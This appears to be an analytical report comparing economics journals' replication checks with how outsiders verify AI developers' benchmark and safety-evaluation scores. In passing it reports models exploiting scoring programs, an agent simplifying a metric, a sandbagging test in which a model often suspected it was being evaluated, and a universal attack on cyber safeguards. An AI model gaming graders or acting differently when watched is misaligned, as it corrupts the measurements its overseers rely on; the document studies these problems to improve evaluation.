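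The 37% is a poor guide to current agents. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ChatGPT worked in Python although the original programs were in Stata or R. A current agent can run the original program, read the error message and try again without a person passing files back and forth. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound on what AI could do. Xu and Yang's workflow reproduced every main coefficient for 94.4% of the papers it could run, although their papers and standards were different. The 94.4% covers only the re-running of code, so it isn't evidence that newer models are better at noticing when the code is wrong.

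### Finding problems without running the code

Running code is often the expensive part in machine learning, so Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, tested how much an agent can find by reading alone. They used GitHub issues, which are public notes that users post about problems with code. An AI filter kept the issues about reproducibility, leaving 7,553 on 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026.

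Each agent received a paper and its code, usually as the code stood just before a user reported the problem. It had no internet access and could not run anything. It listed the problems it expected a user to meet, most likely first, and an AI judge compared the first ten with the real reports. An exact match had to identify the same problem with the same trigger. A related match could, for example, identify a missing file of the right kind but name the wrong one. The best agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, with these results on the ICLR 2026 papers:

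| | Exact matches | Exact or related matches |
|---|---|---|
| Reported problems that the agent found | 25% | 58% |
| Papers where it found at least one | 60% | 90% |
| Papers where it found all of them | 35% | 66% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the 90% figure, but the 25% figure is closer to what an author needs to fix a problem. An author who learns only that the evaluation files are incomplete still has to work out which one is missing. A run cost only $1.26 on average, though, and a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found a related problem in 89% of the papers for $0.29. At $1.26 each, reading all 12,026 papers that Coakley and colleagues counted for 2024 would cost about $15,000, compared with about $11 million for the AEA's procedure.

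Li and colleagues also gave the agents code in which the author had already fixed a reported problem. The best agent reported the old problem in only 3.5% of cases, so it was not just listing complaints that fit any package. This is a narrow test of false alarms because it ignores any other problems the agent might have invented. All 1,149 papers had at least one reported problem, so the results don't show how an agent behaves with a package that works.

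For 89 papers with a single user report, the agent's first suggestion did not match the report. Li and colleagues checked these suggestions by hand and found concrete evidence in the files for all 89. Users often report only the first problem they meet, so the agent may have found others. But the team was reviewing its own benchmark, and GPT-5.5 also judged its own answers, so an outside review of a sample would be useful.

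The agents did best on problems visible in the files, such as missing model weights, absent instructions or settings that differ from the paper. More than half of the reported problems were setup mismatches of this kind. The agents did worse on crashes late in a run and on code that runs but gives a different number. In the wage study, an agent that only reads the files would probably notice that the cleaning program was missing, but it could not find the 0.074 unless the package included the author's log.

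Refine, the AI tool that the AEA adopted in August 2026, has a similar limit. The AEA's announcement does not mention running code, which remains the data editor's job. Rousseau told members that the association will not use the tool to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk. Refine has promised that its providers will not keep the papers or train models on them. Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the Econometric Society now uses the tool too.

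The published evidence for Refine is mostly authors' opinions of it. Rousseau reports that authors in a pilot were overwhelmingly in favour, and Markus Academy's *Modern AI for Economics Research* cites two economists who praised it for finding subtle mathematical errors. The same overview warns that the tool often could not read the tables and figures in empirical papers, a problem its makers were trying to fix. Authors can confirm that a comment was useful, but not that the tool found every error. To measure how many errors it misses, the AEA could run Refine on old manuscripts with known errors.

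### Which steps still need a person

Agents are ready to do most of the routine work of getting code to run. They can list missing files, correct paths, install missing packages and try again after a crash. Such problems stopped most of the notebooks in Samuel and Mietchen's study. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because the author can dismiss a wrong complaint in a minute and a failed repair leaves the original files intact. Authors could run such an agent before submitting, which would save a round of corrections with the data editor.

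Comparing the output with the printed table is also safe to automate if an ordinary program does it. An agent that grades its own work may declare success too early. Xu and Yang avoided this by leaving the arithmetic to fixed code. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes a related safeguard that accepts a run as complete only if the evidence is in the agent's files, whatever the agent writes in its final message. All 12 runs on four papers passed, and the agent matched all 158 results it set out to reproduce.

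But when the agent repeated a paper, it divided the paper into a different set of results, so two runs can both score 100% after checking different things. A person, or a rule fixed in advance, should choose the claims before the agent starts. Someone also has to decide what would count as a fair test of each claim, especially if the agent lacks the resources to run the original experiment. The logged runs on PipeSD and on the parameter value of 2/3 both went wrong in deciding what to test, and more computing power would not have helped the agent that avoided the endpoint.

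How well agents find errors in code that runs is the least settled question. In the 2024 experiment, teams that used ChatGPT found fewer major errors, which suggests that people should read the code themselves. The ICML challenge shows that newer agents, directed by people, can find serious mistakes in papers that had passed peer review, but it doesn't show how many they missed. Until someone repeats the 2024 experiment with current agents, a data editor would be wise to use an agent's list of errors to supplement a human reading.

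A person also has to look into the failures. Suppose that 10 of 100 papers have results that do not reproduce, and that an agent never passes one of these by mistake. If it reproduces 37% of the sound papers, as the AI-led teams did, it clears 33 papers and reports 67 failures, of which only 10 are real. The journal saves a third of the work, but if it published the list of failures, it would wrongly include 57 sound papers. If the agent reproduced 94% of the sound papers, as the human-only teams did, it would report about 15 failures, and two thirds of them would be real. A data editor could then spend most of her time on papers with real problems.

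## How have outsiders checked the scores that AI developers report?

Outsiders usually check an AI developer's score by running the model again on the same benchmark. This is a replication, and partly a robustness check if the outsider also changes the harness. Re-scoring the developer's transcripts would be closer to what the AEA's Lab does, but outsiders received such transcripts in only one of the cases below, a review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

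### Running a public benchmark again

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 itself. Each model attempts all 66 tasks three times, and its score is the average. OpenAI had published scores for some of the same models when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | OpenAI's launch page | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% |
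| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% |

With 198 attempts, the standard error of a score near 59% is at most 3.5 percentage points, so chance could explain all four differences. OpenAI's figures for its own models, Astra and Sol, are lower than those from the outside run, the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI had inflated them. The models rank in the same order in both columns, but Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is 2.1 points in one and 7.1 in the other.

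The outside run mattered more when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 66.4% for the new model and 57.9% for Astra, a lead of 8.5 points. The Astra figure is identical to OpenAI's, so Anthropic probably copied it, and it should not count as a second measurement. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche : Claude Opus 5.5 ou GPT-6, lequel est le meilleur ?* reports that Artificial Analysis found a tie, with both models at 59.6%. The two scores for Opus 5.5 differ by 6.8 points, which could be due to a different setup, chance or both.

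Astra's score had meanwhile risen from 59.1% to 59.6%, the difference between 117 and 118 passes out of 198. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which covers an older version of the benchmark, lists Opus 5.5 first at 87.64% and Astra second at 87.27% on the same harness. Those figures fit 234 and 233 passes out of 267, or three attempts at each of 89 tasks, so this gap may also be a single pass.

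A fresh run of this size can reveal a score that is ten points too high, but not a typing error like the one in the invented wage study. If OpenAI had obtained 56.9% and typed 57.9%, 198 new attempts would not expose the mistake. Reducing the standard error to half a point could take about 9,700 attempts, or nearly 150 per task. Re-scoring would need no new attempts.

### When a rival runs the test

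Developers also run each other's models. As noted earlier, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 at 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. R&D World reports that Anthropic got about 83% and Harbor, reproducing the result for the leaderboard, got about 81%, both using a harness called mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want a low number, but its figure was the higher of the two. The agreement between the two runs suggests that most of the gap to 88.0% came from the harness.

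OpenAI in turn ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional. Astra scored 63.4% and the best Claude model scored 60.9%. OpenAI designed the benchmark, ran the models and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, so an independent run would be useful even if OpenAI followed the procedure exactly. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used Opus 5's answer instead, so the 58.1% listed for Fable 5.1 is partly Opus 5's score.

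OSWorld 2.0 is a test of computer use, and its authors had reproduced the Claude scores for the official leaderboard. OpenAI used scores obtained with the official settings instead of those in Anthropic's system card, for which Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. But on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI reported Claude scores that reflect three modifications from the same system card. The comparison there, 95.9% for Astra and 84.3% for Claude, is fair only if OpenAI made the same modifications when testing its own model.

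### Tests on held-back tasks

If a model has trained on a benchmark's public tasks, an outsider who reruns the benchmark will get the same inflated score as the developer. Anthropic, for example, corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's training data had included the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, and the corrected card gives scores that the benchmark's owner obtained on tasks outside that data.

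The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the ARC-AGI benchmarks, now runs ARC-AGI-3, in which a model plays small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports the model's results on tasks it does not publish.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
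| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens the record of a long session so the model can continue. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between developers. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built. ARC Prize will publish both results from now on.

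Before Astra's release, OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official harness should support retained reasoning and compaction, which had tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol. But its launch page for Astra puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% comes from the standard harness, and admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without saying so. Both numbers are accurate, so a data editor who checked them one at a time would have passed them. The comparison is still misleading, because Sol would presumably have scored well above 7.8% with the Adapter. A fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

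ARC Prize also published the settings that did worse. OpenAI's launch page gives only the highest score across effort settings, and on this benchmark the choice of setting can change the score by up to 3 points with the Adapter and up to 45 on the standard harness. But testing every setting is expensive. The listed costs of the 12 runs total about $359,000, nearly as much as the AEA spent on its data editor in all of 2025, though ARC Prize may not have paid the full amount.

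Private tests can also support a developer's figures. Artificial Analysis worked with the software company Zapier to run 657 private tasks from AutomationBench, which simulates office work across several applications. Astra completed 41.6% of the tasks, Fable 5.1 completed 32.1% and Opus 5 completed 28.3%. OpenAI's launch page lists 41.4%, 31.4% and 26.9% for the same models. The agreement is reassuring, although OpenAI may have used a different set of tasks. Artificial Analysis's headline score for Astra on the same runs is higher, at 68.5%, because that score includes partial credit for unfinished work.

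Readers can't inspect secret tasks, so they have to trust the owner, much as economists trust a secure data centre. Errors in the tasks may also go unnoticed for longer.

### Audits that find faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, a model changes the code and tests check whether the change works. Developers reported scores on the benchmark for years. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

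The 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore lose up to 16 points, and it would lose many of the same points in every re-run. Prior exposure raises scores, since a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. OpenAI chose problems that were hard for models, so the 59.4% is weak evidence about the remaining 362.

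FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors on a similar scale. Its owner, the research group Epoch AI, issued a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, according to the group's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

Even the corrected version has a small discrepancy. OpenAI lists scores of 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8%, 83.0% and 73.2% for five models on this tier. All but the 83.0% match a whole number of correct answers out of 41, and none of the five matches one out of 43. There may be a simple reason for leaving out two problems, but a student at the AEA's Lab would ask the author to explain a discrepancy like this.

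Faulty grading can also give a model credit it has not earned. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from shortcuts, such as exploiting the scoring program. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

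A benchmark's maintainers can correct faults in its grader without changing the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a version 4.1 with the same 66 tasks and updated verifiers, the programs that decide whether an attempt succeeded. An evaluator who had stored the finished work from each attempt could in principle run the new verifiers on it to find out how much of any change in the scores came from the grading.

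### Why the reported scores are hard to compare

A common complaint is that developers run different tests under the same benchmark's name. Their reports on SWE-bench Verified from before OpenAI stopped using it show how much the setups varied.

| Developer and model | Tasks | Attempts averaged | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Not given here | Planning tool |
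| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | No planning tool, reasoning apparently off |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 477 | 4 | |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | 10 | Public interface, three tools |

Some of these differences affect scores more than others. Averaging 25 attempts instead of five makes a score less noisy but doesn't raise or lower it on average. Leaving out tasks can raise or lower the score. Suppose a model solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks. On all 500, it would score 76.3% if it failed the other 23 and 80.9% if it solved them all. That range is wider than many of the leads developers advertise. Turning on reasoning or removing a tool may change the result by more, and nobody can calculate the effect from the published score.

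The differences can have innocent causes. A developer may plan ten runs, lose three to technical faults shortly before a launch, and report the average of five. But a reader who compares the new model's score with last year's will mistake part of the setup's effect for an improvement in the model.

One proposed remedy is for an outside body to run the headline benchmarks before each release, using the same method for every developer. The main objection is that developers train models to work with particular tools, so a uniform harness can understate what a model can do. ARC Prize's results support this objection, since Astra scored at least 34 points higher with the Adapter than its best score on the standard harness. But a developer's own tool does not always raise the score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it got 56%, slightly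 less than the 59.1% from its usual setup. Running both the uniform harness and the developer's own, and labelling each result, would answer the objection at roughly twice the cost.

### Reviewing the developer's methods

An outsider can also examine how a developer tested its model without running anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this and related work confirmatory assessment. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides it into three activities:

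| Activity | What the assessor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication testing | Runs the developer's evaluation again with the same prompts and scoring | Tests that measure the wrong thing |
| Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure the danger in question | Mistakes in how the developer ran them |
| Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from the results to the claim that a model is safe | Differences between the documents and what the developer did |

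The Forum suggests replicating results that are surprising, important for safety, or close to a threshold at which the developer would have to add safeguards. This directs effort to the results where an error would do the most harm. But developers then know in advance which results an assessor is likely to pick, and the assessor gets no estimate of how many of the other results are wrong.

Results near a threshold are also the hardest to check by rerunning the test. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model succeeds in at least 50 of 100 attempts, and it reports 48. If the true success rate is exactly 48%, a second run of 100 attempts will reach 50 about 38% of the time, even though the developer reported its result honestly. An assessor would learn more by reading the original 100 transcripts and then running several hundred new attempts.

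OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, its models with openly available weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further, so OpenAI tested whether an attacker could make it dangerous in biology or cybersecurity by trying adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the model towards harmful abilities. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that outside assessors reviewed this work instead of repeating it, because few organisations beyond the large AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and skills.

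The review took several weeks. OpenAI gave the assessors transcripts from the evaluations and details of the training method. The assessors recommended improvements, some of which changed the final fine-tuning process. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others, much as an author answers a data editor's report.

This check was more useful than approval of a finished report because it came early enough to change the experiment. But as a check on the numbers, it resembles the AEA's cases in which someone reads the code and logs without running anything. The assessors depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, and OpenAI does not mention anyone re-scoring them. Because the weights are open, a well-funded outsider could still repeat the fine-tuning, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with Astra.

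### Outside tests of dangerous capabilities

Outsiders test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, but generally with their own methods. Before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had outside organisations test the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Those who tested for biological and cyber risks could use versions with and without the usual safeguards. Some could also read the model's reasoning. OpenAI also asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a model that does not refuse requests, and to score how much it would help a novice. Outside testers, including METR and a group called Frontier Design, tested Anthropic's latest release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

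The UK AI Security Institute came closer to reusing a developer's test. Its experts attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards with harmful cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied, and OpenAI reports that the experts found a single method that worked on every request. But the institute was looking for a new attack, so its result does not confirm or correct a score OpenAI had published.

Neither OpenAI nor the Frontier Model Forum describes a case of an outsider re-running a developer's own dangerous-capability evaluation and comparing the two results. The Forum explains how to do this but notes that the assessor needs almost the same version of the model and a full record of the prompts and scoring, and that the developer may not want to share either. The AEA faces similar obstacles when an author's data are confidential and has several ways to handle them, so confidentiality alone does not rule out a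 check.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures instead of only validating a company's chosen approach. An independent test is better than a re-run at finding dangers the developer overlooked, but worse at showing whether the developer reported its own results accurately, because a different score may only reflect a different test. The two kinds of check complement each other, but current practice leans heavily towards independent tests.

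The developer also controls much of what the public learns. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, which treats the output of unreleased models as confidential and must approve assessors' publications in advance. OpenAI says it reviews them for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the result. METR and others have published detailed reports under these terms. Still, an assessor who finds an error in OpenAI's figures before launch needs the company's written approval to publish it, whereas an author cannot stop an AEA verifier from reporting an error to the data editor.

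Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels by how much an auditor must take on trust. They place the best current work on the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which kind of claim a test is meant to support and to choose a harness that suits that claim. Its three kinds of claim fit the cases above fairly well.

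| Claim | Setup that OpenAI recommends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do at its best | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget | Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Which model is better | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared or fixed set of harnesses | Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| How well safeguards resist attack | The strongest credible attack for the attacker in question | The UK institute's attack on GPT-5.5 |

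The token limit matters as much as the harness. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in a cyberattack exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report a score as a lower bound if it is still improving at the limit. An outsider using a tenth of the developer's token limit could therefore get a much lower score even if the developer's score were correct.

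OpenAI also asks evaluators to check samples of the attempts every time for problems that distort a score, such as shortcuts, refusals, faulty tasks, answers the model could have seen before, and sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by telling it, in effect, that a high score could block its release. The model still answered essentially every question correctly, but the score alone would have been too reassuring, because Apollo's reviewers found clear signs in 52% of the reasoning records that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition.

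The guidance is sensible, but OpenAI has an interest in parts of it. The company asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own product, and on public benchmarks a strong harness produces scores that help sell a model. On dangerous-capability tests, a developer has the opposite incentive, because a higher score can delay a release or require more safeguards. An outsider could check whether a developer follows the advice consistently by comparing the harness and budget behind its advertised scores with those behind its safety tests. OpenAI leaves tests of misaligned behaviour for later work because it is not yet clear how the choice of harness affects them.

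## Which journal practices carry over to frontier model evaluation reports?

Most of a data editor's routine would carry over to evaluation reports with modest changes. The main exception is the power to refuse publication, because a developer can publish its own report without anyone's approval.

| Journal practice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited package | Needs change | Some files are too dangerous or valuable to publish |
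| README | Carries over | A checker needs to know which files produce which score |
| Completeness check on every report | Carries over | It is cheap and needs no access to the model |
| Run by a non-author | Needs change | Re-scoring and running the model again have to be separate checks |
| Repair rounds | Carries over | The developer can fix most mistakes faster than anyone else |
| Secure access to confidential material | Carries over | Two developers have already agreed to let assessors in |
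| Published outcome | Needs change | Readers can't repeat the check, so they need the checker's report |
| Refusal to publish | Fails for now | No outsider has a comparable power over reports or releases |

### What an evaluation package would contain

The wage study's replication package lets an outsider trace a coefficient back to the survey answers. An evaluation package should likewise make it possible to trace a score back to what the model did, and it would need nine items to do so.

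| Item | What the developer deposits |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | The exact version, the company that served it, and whether safeguards were on |
| Harness code | The code, the identifier of the exact revision, and any time or token limits |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction, including system prompts |
| Tool settings | The available tools, internet access, reasoning effort and sampling settings |
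| Attempts | The number per task and the rule for combining them into a score |
| Grader | The grading program, or the grading model's version, prompt and rubric |
| Transcripts | Every attempt with the grader's verdict, labelled as a trial, tuning or final run |
| Exclusions | Missing tasks and attempts, and settings the developer tried and dropped, with reasons |
| Cost | The tokens, computing time and money needed to repeat each result |

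Most of this list follows *Best Practice*, official guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance mainly covers automated question-and-answer tests. Many of the same practices apply to tests of agents, but such tests raise further problems that are left to other documents.

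The README would serve the same purpose as it does in economics. It would list the transcripts and grader used to produce each score, and note where a checker should not expect an exact match.

The developer could publish the harmless parts, such as the harness code for a public benchmark, and show the rest only to the checker. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each private file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Someone who gets access later could then confirm that the files are the ones used for the report.

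A program could do much of the completeness check. If the README lists 100 tasks with five attempts each, the deposit should contain 500 transcripts, or a list accounting for any that are missing.

*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable format that would help with checking evaluation reports. It has set fields for a task's input, output, model, computing environment and metrics. A benchmark's owner publishes a file that leaves some fields open, and each developer publishes another that fills them in. Software can then check that every required field has an entry of the right kind, but not that the entry is true. The NeurIPS checklist assistant had the same weakness.

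Benjelloun and colleagues tried the format on five benchmark papers. An AI agent wrote the files and covered 97% of the fields on its first attempt. A coding agent then wrote new evaluation programs, with at most three hints from a person. It implemented 97.1% of the metrics correctly from the file alone and 90% from the paper alone. The whole difference comes from one benchmark on brain scans, where the figures were 85.7% and 50%. The trial shows that a short file can be enough, but it is too small to show that the file works better than the paper. The coding agent also sometimes replaced a complicated metric with a simpler one.

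Benjelloun and colleagues want agents to test claims by writing new programs, which differs from tracing a reported number to its source. For an evaluation package, the format would be most useful as an index to the original files.

### Why one run has to become two checks

The AEA can insist on exact agreement for the wage study because the same code run on the same records gives the same coefficient. But a model's answers vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes it always choose the most likely next word. One cause the International Network cites is batching, in which the provider processes several users' requests together. The grouping can affect how the computer rounds its sums. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may diverge.

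The score can also depend on the provider, which may store the model's numbers at lower precision than another provider does or limit how much text the model can take in. The International Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores to spot such problems. This is sensible for someone with her own research question, but a checker who adjusts her setup until it returns the published score can't use the match to confirm that score. The developer should give her a few separate reference tasks with typical results, so that she can test the setup first.

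Re-scoring can follow the journal's strict rule even if an AI did the grading, because the stored verdicts should add up exactly to the printed score. The International Network also recommends comparing an AI grader with human judgements on a representative sample. This comparison matters more than running the grader again, because the grader may repeat the same wrong verdicts.

Rerunning an evaluation requires a statistical tolerance for differences in the results and a model that is still available. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders need stable access, meaning continued use of the same version after the developer has replaced it. AEA authors must keep their data and code for at least five years, and a developer could similarly promise to keep the versions it has evaluated available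 to checkers for a set period. If the developer retires a model anyway, checkers can still re-score the transcripts.

Fresh runs can also be expensive. The listed costs of ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged about $30,000 per run. At that price, repeating 40 results would cost $1.2 million, and repeating five would cost $150,000.

### Forty results in three layers

Suppose a developer reports 40 scores for a new model, each from 100 tasks with five attempts per task. The checker checks all 40 results for completeness, re-scores all 20,000 transcripts, and reruns the model for five results, which she draws at random after the developer has submitted its final numbers. Suppose also that five of the 40 scores are misleading.

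| What went wrong | Reported | Should be | Completeness check | Re-scoring | Fresh run, if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer dropped 30 crashed attempts without saying so | 80.0% | 75.2% | Finds it | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| Someone mistyped the score | 66.4% | 64.6% | Misses it | Finds it | Probably misses it |
| The tests ran on an earlier version of the model | 70.0% | 58.0% | Misses it | Misses it | Probably finds it |
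| An AI grader passed 40 wrong answers | 72.0% | 64.0% | Misses it | Finds it only if people mark a sample | Probably misses it |
| The developer gave the model too few tokens | 20.0% | 45.0% | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The checker finds the dropped attempts by counting transcripts. The folder holds 470 instead of 500, and the list of exclusions is empty. Re-scoring wouldn't reveal them, because 376 passes out of 470 really is 80.0%. The mistyped score is the same kind of mistake as the wage study's 0.080, and re-scoring exposes it in the same way.

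In the case of the earlier model version, an internal label pointed to the wrong model. The report and the transcripts both carry that label, so the package looks complete and the transcripts do score the reported 70%. The checker has a one in eight chance of selecting this result to rerun. The gap between two runs of 500 attempts has a standard error of at most about three percentage points. If she reports only gaps of more than nine points, she will wrongly flag fewer than one in 200 of the sound results she reruns. If she reruns this result, she will still detect the 12-point error more than four times in five.

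A wrong label would probably affect several tests. If it affected 10 out of 40, a random sample of five would include at least one of them 78% of the time. Rerunning a small sample is therefore much better at finding mistakes in shared parts of the setup than mistakes in a single result.

The AI grader would probably pass most of the same wrong answers again. If it was marking a biology test, a biologist who marked a random 50 of the 500 transcripts would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of those wrong answers.

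The Frontier Model Forum says re-runs often reveal implementation errors or scores that depend on small changes in the prompt, but it gives no counts. The checker could also re-run the surprising or near-threshold results that the Forum would pick, but she should report them separately from the five she picks at random.

### Weak elicitation can reproduce perfectly

None of the three layers reveals the problem with the 20% score. Elicitation is part of the setup, and each layer keeps the setup fixed. If the developer stopped every attempt at 200,000 tokens, the transcripts record attempts that ended there, and the grader will fail the same ones each time. A fresh run with the same limit will also score about 20%. Better records would make the results agree more closely but wouldn't improve the test. Similarly, the wage study's 0.074 will reproduce no matter how much of it comes from having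 rich parents.

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if its model scores 40% or more on a test of a dangerous ability. The model would score 45% with enough tokens, but it scores below 40% with the number it was given. If an outsider reproduces the lower score, the developer can release the model without the safeguards and truthfully say that an outsider confirmed its score.

A replication check can also reproduce a score that is inflated by too much tuning. A developer might try 30 prompts on the same 100 tasks and report the best result, which will partly reflect luck. The International Network considers tuning on the final test items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, using 70% to 80% for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. With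 only 100 tasks, this split would make the final score much noisier, so a developer would need either a larger benchmark or separate practice tasks.

The package can make weak elicitation easier to see. A reviewer who has the token limits and the list of discarded settings can ask why the model got 200,000 tokens on a weapons test and two million on a coding benchmark. Somebody then has to do a robustness check by rerunning the weapons test with a stronger setup. If the checker could do a sixth fresh run, this would be a better use of it than another exact repeat.

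### Access to private packages

A transcript from a biological weapons test may contain instructions that the developer wants to keep from people who would misuse them. Journals already handle confidential data through temporary access, trusted third parties and secure data centres, and all three could work for these transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues divide access for evaluators into three levels.

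| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full internals and custom fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

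No single access level quite matches what checking published scores requires. Re-scoring needs a lot of information but no access to the model, while a fresh run usually needs only the ability to send the model questions. Combining AL1's model access with AL2's information would cover all three layers. This would carry less risk than full AL2 access, which exposes word probabilities that outsiders can use to work out details of a model's design. The transcripts would still need protection, because the model's hidden reasoning could be valuable to a competitor.

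Good access alone does not give strong assurance. Brundage and colleagues define four audit levels, and an auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest. A checker who re-scores files from the developer would be near the bottom, because the developer could have edited them. She could learn more from the developer's computing records, which might list runs that those files leave out.

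Developers have recently begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the research labs METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes more access than re-scoring would need: OpenAI will show assessors source code, evaluation data and saved versions of models where their work requires it.

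None of the four appears to be assigned to re-score published results. Transluce comes closest, since it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

OpenAI's terms also allow less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on technical, security or commercial grounds and choose which staff Apollo's assessors may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. A checker could re-score a package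 without talking to anyone, but she may learn from staff that a run is missing from it.

### Repairs and the public record

Repair rounds would work much as they do at the AEA. The developer in the example can restore the 30 crashed attempts, correct the mistyped score and rerun the affected tests on the right version of the model. If the developer changes results after learning which five the checker drew, the checker should draw again.

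The public record needs a larger change. AEA readers can download the package and repeat the check, so they don't need the Lab's report. When much of the package is private, readers have only the report. It should therefore list all 40 results, what the checker did for each, and whether the original number matched. It should also include the numbers from before the repairs. A few dozen such reports would show how often developers get their scores right the first time, which nobody knows now.

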